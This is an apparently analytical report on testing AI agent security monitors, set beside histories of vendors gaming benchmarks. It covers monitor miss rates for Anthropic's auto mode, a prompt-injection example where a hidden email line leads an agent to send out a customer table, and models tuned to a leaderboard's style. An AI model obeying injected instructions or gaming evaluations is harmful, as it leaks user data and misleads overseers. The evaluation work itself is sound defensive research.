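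The miss rate also depends on which actions are counted. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. Counting only the actions it examined, the monitor missed 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9%. These figures are useful to an engineer improving the monitor, but a buyer should use the 81% figure, which includes the unchecked edits, because those edits can do just as much damage.

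An AI model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. If the model made errors at the same rate across all 253 labels, about 30 are wrong. Even if all 30 errors were legitimate actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be about 76%, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the result.

The experiment's evidence on overall benefit is weaker. The agent completed 42 tasks safely (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without any permission checks. Each setup was run once, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of that size between identical runs.

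Sampling error can't explain the gap between this 81% and Anthropic's 17%, since even a generous range for Anthropic's figure stops at about 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and say the two rates are not directly comparable. A confidence interval covers only the random variation in drawing cases from one source, so a bank can't use it to judge which source its own agents resemble.

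### Weighing harms by severity

Detection rates normally count every harmful action equally. Suppose a test contains 90 minor harms, nine serious ones and one disaster. Alder's monitor misses five minor harms and scores 95%, while Birch's misses only the disaster and scores 99%. If a serious harm counts ten times as much as a minor one and a disaster 100 times as much, Alder's monitor detects 98% of the weighted harm and Birch's detects 64%.

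The weights are a judgement about how bad each harm is, and buyers will judge this differently. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database and 10 is leaking a company's entire source code. These grades work well for sorting cases but would make poor weights, because they treat the leak as less than one and a half times as bad as the deleted rows. Testers can avoid choosing weights by publishing results for each severity level, so each bank can apply its own.

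Sometimes the weights don't matter. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for, at grade 7 or above, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity, so any sensible set of weights would favour auto mode. (Users had mostly chosen their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

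Splitting results by severity makes the samples smaller, and the most serious group is usually the smallest. A monitor that catches all nine serious harms in a test could still miss up to 28% of such harms, and catching one disaster is hardly evidence at all. The third premise is therefore realistic for harms that a laboratory can stage hundreds of times in many different ways. For the disasters a bank most wants to prevent, the laboratory would have to invent most of the cases, so the measured rate would depend on how well it imagined them.

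## Shared tests for agent security products

In a shared test, one tester runs several vendors' products against the same attacks and the same ordinary work, so buyers don't have to reconcile figures from separate trials. In 2026 the standards body AMTSO published guidelines for testing agent monitors, and two commercial laboratories published test methods. Neither laboratory seems to have released results by early December. Most of the comparative figures come from academic researchers, who have tested filters and open-source tools more than the commercial monitors a bank would shortlist.

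### The AMTSO guidelines

AMTSO's newest working group wrote the guidelines "at speed", according to a June newsletter (AMTSO, 2026). In a July newsletter, AMTSO (2026) gave 20 July as the end of the public review. The June draft contains the detailed rules, though AMTSO may have changed some before adopting the guidelines on 2 September.

A tester chooses scenarios that match the agents and attacks the vendor says its product can handle, then scores the protection regardless of the product's design. Attacks may come from the user, content the agent reads, a tool someone has tampered with, or instructions an earlier attack left in the agent's memory.

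The tester then records one of six outcomes for each run. For the hidden line in the salesperson's email, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The product blocks the message that contains the customer table |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the table still leaves the company |
| Model refusal | The agent's model refuses to follow the hidden line, with no help from the product |
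| Model recognition | The model remarks that the email looks suspicious but sends the table anyway, and the product does nothing |
| Missed | The table leaves and the product doesn't react |
| Inconclusive | The mail server crashes, so the tester can't tell what would have happened |

Only the first two count in the product's favour, and the tester reports them separately.

AMTSO's first outcome, prevention, includes asking the user for approval. Anthropic's paid testers stopped the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If a bank's staff stopped attacks at the same rate, and a monitor turned 100 attacks into approval requests, about 86 would get through, yet a tester could record 100 preventions. AMTSO does ask testers to distinguish automatic blocking from control by the user, and to describe whether the request gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. Buyers should look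 for that distinction before comparing prevention rates.

A scenario normally counts only if the attack can succeed with the product switched off. Without this rule, a product could get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. AMTSO recommends checking this both before and after the main test, since the model or the tools may change in between.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) shows how badly a test can go wrong without such checks. One fault in a test program dropped 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent but still counted them as attempts, so a product that did nothing would have appeared to stop at least 91%. Another fault caused ordinary technical errors, and tasks the model couldn't do, to be recorded as false positives by the defence. Running the attacks with the product off would expose the first fault. Running the legitimate tasks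 with it off, as AMTSO also asks, would expose the second.

Testers should normally reset the agent's conversation, memory, files and database between scenarios so that one attack doesn't affect the next. Attacks that unfold over time are an exception. For example, a tool may behave well when the agent first connects to it and turn malicious a week later, and a monitor may catch the change only because it kept a record of the tool's earlier behavior. If testers erase that record, they haven't tested this ability and should say so in their report.

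AMTSO wants testers to repeat their tests and report the spread of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail, but it leaves the number of repeats to them. It also wants tests of legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as a bulk export to an approved internal address or a developer's scan for exposed passwords. Testers should publish the false positives from these tests separately so that they aren't hidden in an overall score.

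The final report should also give the number of scenarios in each category and their sources, known model refusals, any delays or extra approval requests, and departures from the published method. But two laboratories could follow every rule and still produce results that a buyer can't compare, because the guidelines don't standardize the attacks, the agent, the ordinary tasks or the false positive rate. AMTSO says its working group should consider publishing standard datasets and reference environments. Until these are available, buyers can compare products only within one laboratory's test.

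### When the model stops the attack

Separating model refusals from prevention can change which product wins. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 attack scenarios against Alder's monitor on an agent with a cautious model, and the same 100 against Birch's on an agent with a weaker model:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model refuses | 70 | 10 |
| Attacks left for the product | 30 | 90 |
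| Attacks the product blocks | 20 | 72 |
| Total stopped | 90% | 82% |
| Product's share of the attacks left to it | 67% | 80% |

Alder could truthfully advertise that 90% of attacks failed in its test. But the model used in the test stopped 70 of them, and a bank that buys Alder's monitor won't get that model unless it already uses it. Of the attacks that the model didn't stop in each test, Birch's product stopped 80% and Alder's stopped 67%.

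This second comparison may also be unfair, because the attacks that get past a cautious model are probably harder to spot. Suppose the 90 attacks left for Birch include the same 30 that were left for Alder, plus 60 easier ones. If Birch blocked all 60 easy attacks, it blocked only 12 of the 30 hard ones, or 40%. Alder blocked 67% of those 30, which puts it ahead again. The laboratory could have avoided the problem by testing both products on the same agent with the same model.

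Even when tested with the same model, products that act at different points are hard to compare. Suppose a filter and a gateway each protect the agent with the cautious model. The filter reads each email before the model does and blocks 80 of the 100 attacks, including 24 of the 30 that would have worked. The gateway can act only on those 30, and it blocks 20. Counting every blocked attack makes the filter look four times as good as the gateway. If the laboratory counts only the 30 attacks that succeed with no product running, the filter stops 80% and the gateway 67%. AMTSO's requirement that attacks work with the product off therefore helps laboratories score different designs on equal terms.

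Many attacks work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in five runs out of ten with the product off and in one out of ten with it on, the product seems to have prevented about 80% of the successes, although ten runs are too few to be sure. Comparing these runs can also show when the product caused the agent to refuse, for example by adding a warning to the email. AMTSO credits the product with a refusal only if the product demonstrably caused it.

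*AgentCanary* (2026) tested three open-source defences, ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield, on five models, and compared each agent's overall score with its score in a run with no defence. Some combinations of defence and model did worse than the model with no defence, which a count of blocked attacks could not have shown. A laboratory's ranking of monitors on one model may therefore not hold for another.

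A test that counts only successful attacks needs more attempts as models improve. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models without safeguards, a laboratory would need more than 330,000 attempts to collect 300 successful attacks. It could collect them quickly by using a weaker model or a scripted agent that always obeys the attacker. Readers would then learn more about the monitor but less about how much it adds to an agent that a bank would actually use. AMTSO allows artificial agents as long as the report makes clear which behaviour was real.

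### SecureIQLab's test of AI firewalls

SecureIQLab published its method in March 2026, before AMTSO's draft. Of its 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks, of which eight concern the model's input, 13 its output, and three the documents it retrieves. The other eight scenarios test for false positives with material such as security training that quotes an attack, or invoice numbers that look like passwords. The laboratory considered 18 products, including Check Point's Lakera, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, Google's Model Armor and Cloudflare's Firewall for AI.

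Each product runs with the default settings its vendor recommends. This is sensible because many customers never change the defaults, and it stops vendors from tuning their products for the test.

SecureIQLab's test mostly covers filters between an application and a language model. It excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol. One attack scenario, "Excessive Agency", checks whether a product stops unsafe use of plugins, and a few others involve harmful commands or database queries written by the model. A bank could take a good score as evidence that a product handles hostile text well, but as weaker evidence that it can follow an agent through a long task.

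For each attack, a product earns 100% if it blocks and logs the attack, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it only logs, and nothing if it does neither. Giving credit for logs is reasonable, since investigators need them, but very different products can get the same score. Suppose Alder blocks 80 of 100 attacks and logs none, while Birch blocks and logs 50, only logs another 40, and does neither for the last ten. Both score 60%, although Birch let through 50 attacks and Alder only 20. A buyer who cares mainly about prevention needs to know how many attacks fell into each of the four categories.

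The method has no separate outcome for model refusals and doesn't require a run with the product off. If the laboratory treated a refusal as a block without a log, a product that did nothing would score 52.5% when paired with a model that refused 70 of 100 attacks. The laboratory could avoid this by recording the product's own verdict on every message. That should be easy, because messages in the laboratory's set-up pass through the product on the way to and from the model.

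SecureIQLab runs every test case several times and combines automated attacks with manual ones, but its published method doesn't include the number of different cases per scenario. If each scenario were a single independent case, a product that stopped all 24 attacks could still miss up to about 12% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. One that passed all eight false positive scenarios could still block up to 31% of similar legitimate work. Testing many varied cases per scenario would narrow these ranges much more than repeating the same few.

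SecureIQLab planned to publish a report on each vendor and a comparative report on 20 July, after giving vendors two weeks to dispute their results. Delays are common in this field, and AMTSO noted on 17 July that its test calendar had a backlog of overdue tests. No scores from the AI test seem to have appeared since, so buyers can't yet see how much the products' scores differ or what the vendors disputed.

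### NSS Labs' test of AI protection systems

On 28 April, NSS Labs (2026) announced a broader test method for "AI Protection Systems", which it describes as products that work outside a model, application or agent to apply guardrails, enforce policy and monitor interactions. This definition fits many agent monitors. The method's eight dimensions include the security of agents and their use of tools, prompt injection, data theft, resilience, accurate enforcement of policy, and performance.

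*NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a white paper on guardrail testing that NSS Labs produced with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft.

NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without showing vendors all of them in advance. Variations on one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks would. An average over all of them could also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the laboratory disguises its attacks in 100 ways and makes 2,000 variations with each disguise. A monitor that misses every attack using one disguise but catches everything else scores 99%, yet an attacker who discovers that disguise will get through every time.

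According to NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*, evasions carry significant weight in the lab's tests of services that filter employees' internet traffic, because a single one can let an entire class of threats past a product. The same weighting would suit tests of agent monitors, and publishing the catch rate for each evasion technique would let buyers see a product's weak spots.

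NSS Labs took comments on its AI method until 15 May. No results seem to have appeared yet from its test or SecureIQLab's. NSS Labs' results may not include a ranking, because the lab tests each product on its publicly documented features and says it doesn't aim to declare a single winner.

In November, the Russian technology site CNews ranked AI firewalls in *Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде (AI Firewall/AI Secure Gateway) 2026* (2026). Orion Soft's StarGuard AI came first with 675 points, followed by Infera AI.Firewall with 630. CNews awarded points for protective functions, logging, performance, and development and support. The criteria include how fast a vendor's support staff respond to critical incidents, so the 45-point gap does not necessarily mean that StarGuard AI stops more attacks.

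### What academic comparisons have found

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the largest independent comparison so far, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised filters, and others are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as filters. The researchers measured detection, false positives, delay and cost, and kept them separate because buyers will weigh them differently.

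On two public collections of prompt injections, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, a rival detector, caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3%. Lakera ranks first on detection alone, but if these rates carried over to a bank whose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about four more harmful actions a day than PIGuard and raise about 141,000 more false alarms. The researchers tested only Lakera's default sensitivity, so the bank might be able to reduce the false alarms by changing it.

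Lakera's results look even worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its own rules. It detected 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. That false positive rate depends heavily on how the prompts were labeled, because Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the tricks attackers use and still counted them as harmless. Lakera could reasonably reply that a customer who disguises an innocent question as an attack should expect a filter to flag it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught fewer of the jailbreaks (86.4%) but flagged only 12.5% of the harmless prompts, so its decisions seem to have depended more on the request and less on the tricks around it.

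The general models did worse on prompt injection, where none caught more than 69.2%. The researchers had asked them to look for harmful content, not specifically for injected instructions, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

*BELLS-O* also shows how a shared test can unintentionally favour one system. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral came first by a wide margin, with about 97% detection. The researchers had used a version of another Mistral model to write 380 of the harmful prompts, and they suspected that the small model was recognising a style similar to its own. After they had a different model rephrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. This is a good reason for testers to disclose where their attacks come from, as AMTSO asks.

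Results can also change with the task and over time. An earlier version of the benchmark, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found that general models consistently beat specialised commercial products, and that none of the five it tested was good enough for high-stakes use. In the 2026 version, specialised filters match the best general models at spotting harmful content and beat them on prompt injection. Waibl and colleagues list the leading products as a single top group when their results are too close to separate. Commercial testers could do the same, because a numbered ranking suggests differences that the data may not support.

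*BELLS-O* did not test agents at work, and other results suggest that its scores would poorly predict how well a filter monitors them. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of its best filters for harmful requests, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of the harmless ones. *ASEval* (2026) used the same model to monitor two AI agents under attack, and it caught only 3.3–17.8% of the harmful runs. It also flagged 2.7–5.2% of harmless conversations, so at the low end it was hardly better than guessing at finding harmful runs. Another filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, caught 2.7–5.6% of the harmful runs.

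The two tests may have used different settings, but that could hardly explain a drop of more than 75 points. More likely, detection fell because harmful requests usually look harmful, while an agent may do harm by running an ordinary command in the wrong place. *ASEval* adds that a filter may flag an attack too late to stop it, so even these low detection rates may overstate how many attacks are prevented.

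Together, these studies cover commercial filters that read text, open models that read agents' records, and open-source defences built into agents. None compares commercial agent monitors on the same working agent, as a bank would need.

### A compulsory core

SecureIQLab and NSS Labs both base part of a product's test on its features. NSS Labs follows the vendor's public documentation. SecureIQLab lets vendors opt in to some domains before testing starts, and discloses which ones they skipped. Vendors have a good case for this, because products do different jobs. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall as a combination of a jailbreak detector, a check on whether the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. Presidio finds and redacts sensitive data, so it would be unreasonable to mark it down for missing insecure code.

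Testing a product on something it wasn't designed to do can produce accurate but misleading scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters against rules based on the EU's AI Act. On a scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety averaged 0.002, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.283 and LLM Guard 0.508. Microsoft's filter is designed to detect content categories such as violence and hate speech, so its score probably reflects a mismatch with the test more than poor quality.

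Products with different claims may undergo different tests, which makes them harder to compare. If each vendor claimed five of NSS Labs' eight dimensions at random, two vendors would share about three dimensions on average, but all six vendors in a group of six would share only about 0.5. Real vendors don't choose at random. SecureIQLab says that every AI firewall vendor tests against prompt injection, so a shortlist would probably have at least that in common. The gaps are more likely to be in newer areas, such as tampered tools and poisoned memory.

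The advantage for a vendor that claims less can also be large. Suppose Alder inspects only text, while Birch inspects text and images:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, out of 100 attacks in text | 95 | 95 |
| Stops, out of 100 attacks in images | 0 (not claimed) | 60 |
| Score on what the vendor claims | 95% | 77.5% |
| Score on all 200 attacks | 47.5% | 77.5% |

Birch is at least as good in every respect, but it scores lower on claimed scope. The bank's customers won't care whether a thief hid the instructions in a sentence or in a picture. AMTSO says tests should focus on the value a product adds for the user, but here that principle conflicts with its rule against penalising a product for attacks outside its claimed scope.

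A compulsory core of tests would resolve much of the conflict. For each type of agent, the tester would choose a few harms that almost any buyer would want to prevent. For an email agent, these might be the theft of customer records, the theft of passwords, and messages that the user never authorised. The tester would try to cause these harms by every common route, using the same agent and model for every product sold as a monitor for email agents. If a product missed an attack that its vendor never claimed to cover, the tester would mark the miss "not claimed" but still count it in the core score. Vendors could add tests of their special features, and the tester would report those results separately.

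All the products would also have to handle the same ordinary emails, which matters as much as facing the same attacks. A monitor that inspects fewer things has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so Alder's false positive rate looks better partly because Alder ignores images. If the products were tested on the same emails and attacks, a bank could see what more Birch's wider coverage catches and how many false alarms it adds.

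The core tests would put specialised tools at a disadvantage. A tool like Presidio might do well on stolen records and fail completely on unauthorised messages, although a bank could sensibly buy it to complement a gateway. NSS Labs similarly says that its results should help companies find technologies that work together. The best solution is probably to publish a separate result for each harm and let vendors enter combinations of products. A redaction tool and a gateway that together stop 98% of thefts would then get credit for it, and a buyer planning to rely on only one of them could see what it would miss.

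AMTSO's draft already contains the beginnings of a core. It lists the routes of attack in order of importance and advises testers who can't cover them all to start at the top. It ranks attacks through the user's own instructions first and attacks through content the agent reads second. For an email agent, that order should be reversed, because anyone can send the salesperson an email.

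## Gaming a test and overstating its result

A well-designed shared test can still mislead buyers if vendors prepare for it dishonestly or exaggerate their results. The fourth premise is that vendors do neither. The history of security testing gives good reason to doubt this, although some of what vendors do to raise their scores is ordinary engineering that also helps customers.

Four practices are easy to confuse. Each has an honest form and a deceptive one, shown here for Alder's monitor:

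| Practice | Honest form | Deceptive form |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a special version | Alder enters its strictest setting, and the report names that setting | Alder enters its strictest setting, sells a looser one by default and tells nobody |
| Tuning to known cases | Alder fixes the weakness that let an attack through | Alder blocks the one email address that the laboratory uses in its attacks |
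| Choosing which results to publish | Alder tries ten designs, picks the best and reports how it does on new attacks | Alder runs ten tests and reports the best score as if it were the only one |
| Advertising a true result | "Blocked 198 of 200 attacks on an email agent in March" | "Stops 99% of attacks on AI agents" |

In the honest forms, customers get the product that was tested, and readers know how the vendor got the score. Tuning is the hardest to judge, because a vendor is supposed to learn from a test. When Apollo Research's attacks exposed weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, as its customers would want. After a fix like that, though, a new score is convincing only if it comes from attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

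### Qihoo 360's two engines

An antivirus program uses one or more engines to decide whether a file is malicious. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 put several in its product, including its own, QVM, and one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender. In early 2015 the product was doing very well in tests. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, it shared first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in one laboratory's latest round and came fifth in another's.

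On 30 April 2015 three laboratories, AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and Virus Bulletin in Britain, issued a joint statement accusing Qihoo of cheating. *Revealed*, by the security writer Graham Cluley, quotes their findings. Every product Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets received versions with the opposite settings. The laboratories expected those versions to give considerably less protection and more false positives. Users could change the engine, but most keep the default settings.

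Qihoo also admitted that it had switched on detection of cracked software and of programs that generate fake licence keys, and that it had directed the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

Qihoo denied manipulating the tests. *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* (South China Morning Post) reports the company's claim that it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said it used its own engine in the public version because most of its users had devices with little computing power, and the other engine "to satisfy lab conditions". A statement quoted in *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) adds that the laboratories had confirmed the configuration. Qihoo also argued that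 Western laboratories treat some harmless Chinese add-ons as malware, and that every Chinese vendor modifies its product for foreign tests.

Some of this is reasonable. A lighter engine may suit a slow computer, and a foreign laboratory can misjudge software it doesn't know. But these are arguments for testing the version that Chinese users had. The two sides disagree about what Qihoo declared, and the laboratories say they needed several requests to get the engine settings confirmed. Even if Qihoo had told the laboratories everything at the start, people who read the rankings would still have thought the scores described the ordinary product.

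Qihoo accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of doing the same. According to Computerworld, the laboratories found code marked with the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, but no evidence that it gave them a significant advantage. The laboratories said that both companies had good reasons for the code and that Qihoo's own products contained similar code.

Qihoo announced that it was leaving the tests, but *Qihoo 360*, AV-TEST's record of the company's results, shows it back by August 2015, with both engines named beside the product. In October 2017 AV-TEST listed two configurations separately. With the default engine, the product scored 1 out of 6 for protection and earned no certificate. With engines from Bitdefender and Avira, it scored 4 and earned one. These are later versions, so they can't settle the 2015 dispute, but they show how much the choice of engine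 can matter. Listing configurations separately is also a good way to report results for agent monitors that come with several settings.

### Tencent's list of file names

Within a week, Tencent was also caught cheating. AV-TEST runs a speed test of how much an antivirus program slows a computer while it opens common applications. Tencent's results improved so much from one month to the next that the laboratory became suspicious. Andreas Marx, AV-TEST's chief executive, explained the trick in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. Tencent's product had a list of file names that it didn't scan, such as "AcroRd32.exe", Adobe's PDF reader. The list contained all the programs in the speed test, even obscure ones, and grew each month to include those in the next test. When the laboratory renamed the files, Tencent's product became much slower.

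Unlike Qihoo, Tencent had given everybody the same software. In a statement reproduced in *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015), Virus Bulletin said that Tencent's changes were in all recent public versions, did little for normal users and could even weaken the product's protection. Malware with the right file name might have escaped the scanner. The three laboratories revoked the affected awards for 2015.

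Tencent seems to have learned about new tests from its own product. John Hawes, then Virus Bulletin's chief of operations, told The Register that it was "very difficult to keep anything secret" because the software constantly sent data back to the company (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*). The problem is worse with agent monitors. Many run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives the full text of every attack in the test.

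### The best of 27 tries

A vendor can also inflate its score without changing the product. Suppose Alder's monitor catches 95% of attacks, and Alder tests it 27 times, using 200 new attacks each time. The best of the 27 scores will be about 98% on average, purely by luck. If Alder publishes only that score, its advertised miss rate will be less than half the true rate, even though the laboratory did nothing wrong.

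*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 unreleased language models in a public ranking, Chatbot Arena, shortly before it launched Llama 4 in 2025. Chatbot Arena lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. The researchers examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also found ten unreleased models from Google, none from academic laboratories, and another 16 from Meta in the Arena's separate ranking for images. Providers could see how each unreleased model did and release only the one they preferred.

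To find out how much luck matters, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different candidates for the same release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and so competes with the companies they criticise.)

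LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper. It correctly points out that the error bars of the two identical copies overlap. A lead of 17 points means winning only about 52% of votes. In LMArena's own simulation, a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points, and the gain disappeared as new votes came in.

The simulation is the paper's weakest part. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes gains from real differences in quality with gains from luck. If the 27 variants differ in quality, choosing the best one gives users a better model, and helping with that choice is part of the purpose of a ranking, so only the gain from luck is misleading.

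That distinction is sound, but luck can still affect scores when there are few votes. The error bars on the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If a provider tested 27 identical models with that much uncertainty, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. With three times as many votes per model, it would be about 13 points too high. The same applies to monitors, where a laboratory may have only a few hundred independent attacks and no steady supply of new ones to correct a lucky score.

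The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking, which also hides how a company's other models did. The Arena says it publishes only the released model's score. Yet when Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. This may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", as *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts. That would resemble the Qihoo case more than a lucky draw.

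The paper also gives evidence of tuning. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that the gain may not carry over to the real ranking because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can learn the style of a test without becoming much better at anything else. Companies with more models in the Arena also collect more of its data, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it.

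Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score permanently, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, retire models evenly across types of provider, choose contests fairly and list every model it removes. LMArena agreed to parts of this. It promised to state explicitly that any provider may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. This deals quite well with scores that are high by luck, but it doesn't reveal how the discarded variants scored.

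### Defences and how vendors could get around them

A laboratory's simplest defence against special versions is to get the product the way a customer would, preferably under another name. Downloading a public copy isn't always enough. AV-TEST already said in its report on tests from late 2014 that it used default settings and the latest publicly available versions, but some of Qihoo's altered versions were on pages that looked public. Testing what customers actually use is harder with business products, because customers rarely keep the default settings. AV-TEST said its tests of such products in late 2015 used "settings as provided by the vendor". A company that sells agent monitors to banks may want several meetings before it gives anyone an account, so a secret purchase may be impossible.

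The laboratory should then check that the tested version matches the one on sale. For software that customers install, it can compare the files. A cloud service has no files to compare, and the vendor could apply a lower threshold to the laboratory's account without the laboratory noticing. The laboratory could ask a few real customers to run 200 of the test actions through their own accounts. If the monitor blocks 190 of them for the laboratory and only 150 for the customers, the vendor should explain the difference. There may be an innocent reason, since customers choose their own settings and vendors update their products. Comparing versions also would not detect Tencent's trick, because Tencent's customers had the same list of file names as the laboratories.

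Hidden cases work better against tuning, at least the first time. After that, the vendor may have a copy, so the laboratory has to keep replacing them. It can also use the old cases to find out who has tuned. Suppose it tests both monitors on 500 attacks from last year and 500 new ones:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Catches on last year's attacks | 98% | 93% |
| Catches on new attacks | 85% | 91% |

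Alder has probably learned last year's attacks. Its 13-point drop is far too large to be chance, and Birch's score hardly changed, so the new attacks aren't just harder for everyone. A bank should go by the second row, where Birch is ahead.

An even easier method is to change details that shouldn't matter. AV-TEST caught Tencent by renaming files, and a tester of monitors could change the names, email addresses and wording in an attack while keeping its purpose. A commenter on Cluley's article, who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier, argued that the laboratories should have been doing this all along and that their method was as much to blame as the vendor. The commenter had a point, because renaming files is easy and other vendors will be tempted to beat a test that one has beaten with a list of file names.

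Publishing every entry stops vendors from hiding bad results, provided they must register before they see a score. A laboratory can enforce this for its own tests but not for a vendor's private trials. Alder could build an imitation of the test, try 27 versions of its monitor and enter only the best one. This is mostly harmless if the laboratory then uses new attacks, because a version that won by luck will have no advantage against them. Some vendors may also decide not to enter if they can't withdraw a bad result.

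AgentShield, a benchmark with 537 test cases for agent security products, uses a newer method called cryptographic commitment for vendors that don't want to hand over their software. The vendor first submits a hash, a short code that is calculated from the product's files and changes if they change. The benchmark's operators then reveal a random number that determines which cases to run. The vendor runs them on its own computers and returns a signed record of the results. Because the vendor commits before it knows the cases, it can't choose the easy ones or swap in another version afterwards.

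AgentGuard, the only product listed under this protocol, leads AgentShield's table with 98.4 points, while Lakera Guard has 79.4. The protocol leaves several ways to cheat, though there is no sign that AgentGuard used any of them. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the file produced the answers, so a vendor could have used another program on its computer. The vendor may also have tuned its product to the test before committing, since AgentShield describes itself as open and reproducible. A vendor could also abandon runs that go badly, unless the operators publish every commitment, including those without a result. The laboratory could prevent vendors from substituting another program by running the committed files itself, but vendors choose this protocol to keep their files private.

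### Everybody wins at MITRE

A vendor that takes a test honestly can still mislead buyers in its advertising. In its yearly ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates known hacking groups and records what each security product detects or blocks. It publishes detailed results for each product but no overall score. When it released the 2025 results, MITRE (2025) said the evaluations "do not rank vendors". Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, explains that they aim to help organisations find the product that fits their needs.

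Vendors have declared themselves winners of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations anyway. TechSpective (2022) told readers that Cybereason had achieved the best results in the evaluations' history, with "No spin or creative manipulation", and invited them to a Cybereason webinar. For the 2024 round, Cynet called itself the only vendor with 100% protection and 100% detection visibility that had no false positives and needed no configuration changes. Viscusi wrote in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that SentinelOne had "demonstrated its dominance" in the same round with 100% detection and no delays. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% detection of individual attack techniques in two successive rounds, also without delays or configuration changes.

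The claims of Cynet, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks could all be true, because each company chose its own combination of measures. If MITRE reports six measures, a vendor can pick from 63 combinations and needs to come first in only one. A claim of 100% detection also would not reveal a vendor's false positive rate. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates in 2024.

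Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised buyers to distrust any vendor that claims 100%. In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), Mellen says such a vendor is probably showing only the results that suit it, using settings unrealistic for a real company, or treating the exercise as a competition. This is a good rule of thumb, although a product can legitimately score 100% on a small or easy set of attacks. SecurityWeek noticed that after the 2025 round, vendors mostly stopped declaring outright victory and instead advertised 100% in particular categories.

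By then many of the largest vendors had left. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on product development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other possible reasons. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the test may have become too hard and that a yearly forum with vendors had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor said MITRE had begun recording how many alerts each product raised, which penalises products that flag everything. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security.

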